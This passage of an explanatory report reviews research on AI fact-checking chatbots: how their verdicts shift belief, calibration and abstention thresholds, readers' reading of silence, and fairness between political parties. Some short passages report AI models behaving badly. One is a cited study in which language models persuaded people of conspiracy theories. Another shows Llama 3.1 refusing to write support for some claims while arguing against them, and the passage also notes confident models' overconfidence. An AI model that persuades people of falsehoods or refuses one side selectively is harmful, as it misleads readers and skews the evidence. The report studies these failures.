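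People's willingness to accept a verdict also makes errors harmful. A wrong verdict on a true headline reduced trust in it about as much as a correct verdict increased it. Using the first study's figures and leaving out unverifiable verdicts, a chatbot that is right about 90 per cent of true headlines would raise average trust in them by 0.9 × 0.93 − 0.1 × 0.96, or 0.74. At 60 per cent, the gain would be only 0.17. The chatbots in the experiment were right about 80 to 91 per cent of the time, partly because He and colleagues told them to cite fact-checkers where possible, but a chatbot asked about Maple Street at half past two would have no fact check to cite.

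The 2023 study of AI checks on headlines, described earlier, tested a weaker checker. ChatGPT labelled only 15 per cent of true headlines as true, according to He and colleagues, and its checks did not generally help people tell true news from false. They lowered belief in true headlines that ChatGPT wrongly labelled false, and raised belief in false headlines that it labelled uncertain.

The new experiment probably overstates how much chatbots change minds in ordinary life. The same people rated each headline before and after hearing a verdict, so some may have changed their answers because they thought the researchers expected it. The experiment also didn't test whether the changes lasted. Participants had to consult a chatbot, whereas a voter who likes a rumour may never ask one. When participants could choose between chatbots, 89 per cent of liberals picked the left-leaning one and 64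 per cent of conservatives the right-leaning one. These preferences matter less if both chatbots give accurate verdicts, but they would give a biased chatbot a loyal audience.

### AI, experts or the crowd

AI may have an advantage with people who distrust professional fact-checkers. Hegemann (2025), in *AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans’ engagement*, showed Republicans a simulated social media feed with invented posts endorsing real statements by Donald Trump, most of them false. Hegemann randomly varied whether a post had a label and whether it came from AI, independent fact-checkers or Community Notes, then recorded whether people reacted, commented or reposted. The main analysis covers 1,209 people.

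AI labels reduced engagement with false posts the most. Labels from independent fact-checkers had no reliable effect. Community Notes were more effective than fact-checker labels in the main analysis, but that result did not hold in further checks. Hegemann suggests that Republicans may see AI as less biased than fact-checkers or other users, though the experiment did not test this.

The effects were small. Pooled across all types, labels reduced engagement with misleading posts by 1.8 percentage points, from 57.5 per cent without a label. Engagement is also an imperfect measure of belief, since people can comment on a post to disagree with it. The sample included no Democrats, so the experiment can't show whether AI labels would work equally well on both sides.

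Research on other labels gives some reason to expect differences between the parties. He et al. cite survey experiments in which Facebook and Twitter warning labels worked less well on Republicans. They also cite an experiment by Horne (2025) in which labels from an unspecified AI worked better than labels from other sources for people with little trust in news organisations. This fits Hegemann's explanation. But people may stop seeing AI as neutral as they come to associate particular chatbots with a party. The experiment with slanted chatbots is mildly encouraging, because most participants noticed the slant and still changed their ratings.

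### Do corrections backfire?

A correction backfires if it makes people believe the false claim more strongly. *When Corrections Fail* (Nyhan and Reifler, 2010) made the idea well known. In one of its experiments, conservatives who read that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction became more convinced that such weapons had existed. If backfiring were common, an automated system that corrected partisans quickly and often would do more harm than good.

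Later research has found little sign that corrections backfire. Wood and Porter (2019) tested corrections on more than 10,000 people, using 52 issues chosen because backfire seemed likely, and none of the corrections caused it. He and colleagues review this work and conclude that backfire is uncommon and that corrections usually make the beliefs of both parties' supporters more accurate. One of the studies they cite found that fact-checkers' warnings influence even people who distrust fact-checkers. Party can still affect how much people change their beliefs, and the effect of a correction may fade with time.

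The best opposing evidence is a 2020 experiment, cited by Hegemann, in which AI labels made Republicans more likely to share false information. The later experiment found the opposite, perhaps because people had become used to AI by 2025, but the two studies used different materials and measures. Sharing can also rise without any change in belief, for example if people repost a labelled claim to complain about the label.

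With AI corrections, persuading people of false claims now looks like a bigger risk than backfire. He and colleagues cite a preliminary study by Costello and colleagues (2026) in which language models increased belief in conspiracy theories as effectively as they reduced it. The explanations and links that make an AI correction convincing can make a false one convincing too, and a reader who trusts the chatbot has little reason to check it elsewhere.

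## When should an automated checker stay silent, and how should its errors fall between parties?

An automated checker should stay silent when it is too likely to be wrong. This requires a reliable estimate of its own accuracy, but recent tests show that language models are often overconfident. Silence can also mislead readers, who may take the lack of a warning as a sign that a rumour is true. If one party's supporters post more falsehoods, the errors the checker makes when it does answer cannot be equal for both parties on every measure.

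### Answering only above a threshold

A checker that can abstain gives a verdict only when its confidence exceeds a chosen threshold. Coverage is the share of claims it answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. A higher threshold usually lowers both. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) traces the idea to Chow, who showed in 1970 that a confidence threshold is the best rule when abstaining carries a fixed penalty.

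The right threshold depends on how much harm a wrong verdict does. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) scores a system with threshold τ as follows:

utility = coverage × (1 − selective risk − τ)

This amounts to adding 1 − τ for each right answer, subtracting τ for each wrong one and counting silence as zero. At a threshold τ of 0.9, one wrong verdict cancels out nine right ones. Suppose a checker answers 60 of 100 rumours and gets three wrong. Its utility is 0.60 × (0.95 − 0.90), or 0.03. If it answered all 100 and got 15 wrong, its utility would be −0.05, which is worse than staying silent on every rumour.

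All this assumes the checker is calibrated, meaning that it is right about 90 per cent of the time when its confidence is 90 per cent. In the invented figures below, it is well calibrated on health hoaxes but overconfident on political claims.

| Checker's confidence | Claims in each subject | Right on health | Right on politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | 500 | 95% | 80% |
| 70% to 90% | 300 | 80% | 65% |
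| Below 70% | 200 | 60% | 55% |

With a confidence threshold of 90 per cent, the checker answers 500 of 1,000 claims in each subject. It gets 25 wrong on health (5 per cent) and 100 wrong on politics (20 per cent). If its operator accepts one wrong answer in ten, the threshold is safe for health but allows twice the accepted number of errors on politics. Testing both subjects together would give an error rate of 12.5 per cent, which is too high for health and too low for politics.

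*Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) found this kind of unevenness in real models. Among answers given with 90 to 100 per cent confidence in six subjects, including nutrition and human geography, the gap between confidence and accuracy varied by subject. Calibrating each subject separately fixes this, but it requires labelled examples from that subject. According to the paper, a predictor built on trivia questions may do badly on politics. An operator would therefore need labels for which political claims are true, and people dispute such labels.

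Calibrating a checker on similar claims can also stop it from treating slogans as factual statements. In *Calibrating Small Language Models for Claim Check-Worthiness Detection* (2026), a model gave a vague remark about what both American parties had always tried to do a check-worthiness score of 0.80, when the correct score was 0. Adjusting for the model's errors on similar labelled claims lowered the score to 0.00. The same adjustment raised the score of a checkable statement about Obama's promise that people could keep their doctor from 0.10 to 0.80.

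### How well models judge their own answers

A model's stated confidence is a poor guide to its accuracy. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on scientific claims, the gap was 23.5 percentage points. Combining the model's internal certainty with the consistency of its reasoning reduced the gap to 12.9 points, which is still too large to make a 90 per cent confidence threshold reliable.

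Newer models with web search report equally high confidence. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, a 2026 study by the fact-checking platform Lenz, five leading models judged 997 user-submitted claims. They rated their confidence at 9 or 10 out of 10 for 76 per cent of their answers, yet all five chose the same verdict on only 37 per cent of the claims. On 23 per cent, at least two models were two or more steps apart on a five-step scale from true to false. When verdicts differed, at least one model must have been wrong, but the study had no truth labels to show which.

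The models disagreed on 75 per cent of health claims and 66 per cent of political ones, the reverse of what the invented table would suggest. The difference could be chance, and disagreement is not the same as error. Still, an operator should measure calibration in each subject instead of assuming that politics is worse. The models agreed far more often when all five were confident, so it might be sensible to publish a verdict only then, although this would not catch mistakes that all five share.

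Another way to measure a model's confidence is to count how often it gives a definite verdict. In *Scaling Truth*, Qazi, Khan and colleagues (2025) tested nine models, without web search, on 5,000 fact-checked claims. The smallest, a version of Llama-2, gave a definite verdict on up to 88 per cent of claims and was around 60 per cent accurate. GPT-4o's verdicts were up to 89 per cent accurate, but it gave one on fewer than 40 per cent of claims. At those rates, the small model would give about 35 wrong verdicts per 100 claims and GPT-4o about four. These models are old, and o1-preview, an early reasoning model, already gave verdicts on 72 per cent of claims with 84 per cent accuracy.

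Models also abstain at the wrong times. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna and colleagues gave models summaries of PolitiFact articles and examined when they answered "not enough information". The models typically gave this answer on fewer than 10 per cent of claims. They often gave it when they had the matching article, and often failed to give it when they didn't. The test is a little harsh, because a model that remembered the right verdict without the article was still marked wrong for answering. More worrying for debunking, abstentions were nearly twice as common on "pants on fire" claims, perhaps because the search found the matching article less often.

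Abstention may bring no benefit even when it works as intended. Yang (2026), in *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation*, tested a GPT-5.4 agent that could search the web and answer "uncertain". It abstained on 6 of 95 claims and got 87 of the other 89 right (97.8 per cent). Without the option to abstain, the same model with web search got 93 of 95 right (97.9 per cent). Both versions made two errors, so the six abstentions did not reduce the total. The claims were probably too easy, since the model got 96.8 per cent right without search. A fairer test would use new political rumours, for which the evidence is much weaker.

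### What readers make of silence

If a checker abstains, a platform may show the post without a label. Readers who see labels on other posts may then assume that this one passed a check, which *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) calls the implied truth effect. The table shows the proportion of false stories that people were willing to share in an experiment by David Rand and colleagues, as reported in Engineers Ireland's *The catch to putting warning labels on fake news*.

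| Labels that people saw | False stories with a warning | False stories without a label |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 29.8% |
| Warnings on some false stories | 16.1% | 36.2% |
| Warnings, plus "verified" labels on some true stories | 13.7% | 26.9% |

Warnings alone therefore reduced sharing of the false stories that carried them but increased sharing of those that didn't. If the size of both effects didn't depend on how many stories had warnings, a platform would have to label at least 32 per cent of false stories to reduce sharing overall (6.4 / 20.1). NewsGuard found flags on only about 7 per cent of false midterm claims on X.

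However, the harm should shrink when warnings are rare. Suppose half of all stories are false and only false ones get warnings. If the platform labels half of the false stories, a third of the unlabelled stories are false, so a missing label is informative. If it labels 7 per cent of them, 48 per cent of the unlabelled stories are false, and a well-informed reader would learn almost nothing from a missing label. The danger is that readers may overestimate how much the platform checks.

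The "verified" labels probably helped because a missing label could then mean that nobody had checked the story. A platform could also tell readers this directly, though the wording matters. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* describes an experiment in which ChatGPT gave uncertain answers about two of the 20 false headlines. Among people who had to read its answers, belief in those two rose by 9 percentage points and willingness to share them rose by nearly 10. Two headlines are too few to prove much, but the phrasing may explain the rise. ChatGPT's uncertain answers often called the event possible before adding that it had no information. The wording "Nobody has checked this yet" would avoid suggesting that the event is possible.

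### Equal treatment has several meanings

Suppose supporters of parties A and B each publish 1,000 posts, and 10 per cent of A's and 20 per cent of B's are false. For both parties, a checker flags 80 per cent of false posts and 5 per cent of true ones.

| | Party A | Party B |
|---|---|---|
| False posts flagged | 80 of 100 | 160 of 200 |
| True posts flagged | 45 of 900 | 40 of 800 |
| Share of all posts flagged | 12.5% | 20% |
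| Share of flags that are wrong | 36% | 20% |

Supporters of both parties can complain, B's because they receive 60 per cent more flags and A's because more than a third of the flags on their posts are wrong. Yet the checker has the same error rates for both. Its flags are less reliable for A because A's supporters write fewer false posts and more true ones, so a larger share of the flags fall on true posts.

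Two formal standards of fairness are independence, which requires equal flag rates, and separation, which requires equal error rates. *Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) describes a proposal to use both to measure political bias in hate speech detection on YouTube. People may also want equal precision, which means that a flag is equally likely to be right for either side.

When one side posts more falsehoods, each standard can make the checker miss a larger share of one side's falsehoods than of the other's. If the checker flagged only 12.5 per cent of B's posts, it could catch at most 125 of B's 200 false ones, so it would miss at least 37.5 per cent of them, compared with 20 per cent of A's. To make 80 per cent of the flags on A's posts correct, the operator might raise the threshold for A until the checker caught 60 false posts and wrongly flagged 15 true ones. It would then miss 40 per cent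 of A's falsehoods, twice the rate for B.

Even overall accuracy differs. *Fairness-Aware Multi-Group Target Detection in Online Discussion* (2024) includes a theorem that equal error rates conflict with equal accuracy when two groups have different shares of positive cases (here, false posts). The checker is right about 93.5 per cent of A's posts and 92 per cent of B's. The gap is the difference in the share of false posts multiplied by the difference between the two error rates:

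(0.10 − 0.20) × (0.05 − 0.20) = 0.015

Suppose a checker wrongly flags true posts at the same rate for both parties, and misses false posts at the same rate for both. Its overall error rate will still differ between the parties unless they post equal shares of falsehoods or the checker wrongly flags true posts at the same rate as it misses false ones.

Equal error rates seem the best of these standards for debunking, because someone who posts a true claim runs the same risk of a wrong flag whichever party they support. Equal flag rates would protect the side that posts more falsehoods. But an operator who chooses equal error rates should also publish the precision for each side, because readers have good reason to trust a flag on A's posts less.

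A checker could meet that standard in the answers it gives and still favour one side through the claims it declines to assess. In *(Fact) Check Your Bias* (2025), Llama 3.1 refused to write passages supporting some claims, including ones about Trump and COVID-19, but wrote passages against the same claims. A system that weighs the two passages would have evidence for only one side. In *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025), a GPT model rejected misinformation about the far-right German party AfD more strongly than misinformation about other parties, even on subjects where it had little knowledge. Those rejections were correct, but a model that rejects claims without the relevant knowledge may also reject true ones. An audit should therefore count abstentions as well as errors, and include true claims for each side.

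Comparing a checker's errors between parties also requires deciding whose party counts. *Justice in Misinformation Detection Systems* (2022) separates the people who seek information, those who post it, those it is about and those who supply the evidence. In the Maple Street case, these are the voters, the candidate, the county clerk and the office that issued the statement. A checker could have equal error rates on posts by both parties' candidates, yet leave false accusations uncorrected more often when they target one party's clerks.

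### Unequal suspensions under neutral rules

The best-known evidence on unequal enforcement comes from Mosleh et al. (2024), published in *Nature*. They sampled 9,000 Twitter users who had posted election hashtags in October 2020, half of them for Trump and half for Biden. By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6 per cent of the Trump group and 4.5 per cent of the Biden group. The Trump group had also shared about four times as many links to low-quality news sites in the month before the election, so users' actions, rather than biased policies, could explain the difference in suspensions.

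Eight fact-checkers and politically balanced groups of ordinary people both rated 60 news sites to determine which were "low-quality". According to Reason's *Can Differences in 'Misinformation' Sharing Explain Political Disparities in Social Media Suspensions?*, 970 Republicans and Democrats took part, and the pattern also held when the researchers used only the Republicans' ratings. The researchers found similar associations in seven other datasets, covering 16 countries between 2016 and 2023.

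A neutral rule can easily produce a gap as large as Twitter's. Suppose a platform suspends anyone who receives five or more flags in 20 posts. At the flag rates in the example above, 12.5 and 20 per cent, it would suspend about 9.5 per cent of A's supporters and 37 per cent of B's. That is nearly four times as many, although B's posts attract only 1.6 times as many flags. (This assumes that everyone on a side has the same flag rate and that flags are independent.)

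The study shows that unequal suspensions alone are not proof of bias, but Mosleh and colleagues say it can't rule out bias by Twitter. They don't know why Twitter suspended each account. The period also included the attack on the Capitol in January 2021, after which accounts could have broken rules unrelated to misinformation.

The balanced ratings largely answer the objection that left-leaning fact-checkers decided what counted as misinformation, but the choice of material is a harder problem. The researchers rated outlets, so an accurate story from a low-rated site counted against whoever shared it. The 60 sites were the most shared in the mainstream, hyper-partisan and fake news categories. If the compilers of those categories had searched harder for bad sites on the right, balanced raters could not have corrected for the missing ones on the left. The dates also matter. Reason points out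 that Trump's supporters were naturally more likely to share stolen-election claims in 2020, and suggests that Democrats shared more dubious excuses for losing in 2016.

The later study *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2025) uses Community Notes instead of ratings of outlets. X's users had flagged 2.3 times as many posts by Republicans as by Democrats, and Republicans were not meaningfully overrepresented on the platform. This makes biased fact-checkers an unlikely explanation for the difference. But volunteers choose which posts to write notes on, and notes on the most divisive posts rarely appear, so the ratio may not hold for all false posts.

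### Alternatives to a verdict

A checker that is too unsure to give a verdict can still publish something useful. At 2:30 p.m., when the Maple Street rumour is 20 minutes old and the county has not issued a statement, the checker could respond in several ways.

| Response | Possible message |
|---|---|
| Verdict | "This is false." |
| Added context | "The county has not commented. Its election office can tell you whether the station has ballots." |
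| Referral to a human | "We have asked a fact-checker to look into this." |
| Statement of what is disputed | "Some voters say they were sent home. Others say there are plenty of ballots." |

Researchers have tested verdicts most directly. In *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (2024), labels from the platform, other users, fact-checkers and an AI tool all reduced trust in false posts. All except the labels from other users also significantly reduced people's willingness to share the posts. But in the ChatGPT experiment, belief in true headlines fell by nearly 13 percentage points when ChatGPT called them false. A wrong verdict on Maple Street could persuade people that voters who were turned away are lying.

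Evidence also supports adding context. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* cites a study in which Twitter's warning labels had no overall effect on how people interacted with posts, but labels that gave context or a good explanation could reduce interaction. Adding context suits a new rumour because, before a checker can judge the claim, it can report what officials have published and where voters can ask.

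Some indirect evidence supports having a checker refer the posts it abstains on to people. In an experiment that tested both, fact checks written by humans improved people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones by 18 percentage points, while ChatGPT's did not improve it. But the human checks were ready before the experiment began, so it did not test whether people could write them quickly enough. If a checker abstained on 6 per cent of the posts in X's largest feed for AI note writers, as Yang's did on much easier claims, it would refer about 1,500 posts a day. People would need to check election rumours first.

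When a disagreement is about meaning, as with the manufacturing jobs, a checker can help by stating what is disputed. Many abstention rules would keep it silent instead. The rule in *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), designed for scientific claims, subtracts the score for contradicting evidence from the score for supporting evidence and abstains if the difference is small. It would treat a claim with scores of 0.80 and 0.75 the same as one with scores of 0.05 and 0, because both differences are 0.05, and abstain on both even though the first has plenty of evidence to report on each side. Keeping the two scores separate would let the checker describe the dispute.

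For Maple Street, the same kind of statement could mislead, because records can settle the dispute. At half past two, adding context is the safest choice. Once the county publishes the delivery receipt, the checker should give a verdict and link to the receipt, because continuing to report that voters disagree would make a false rumour look like an open question.
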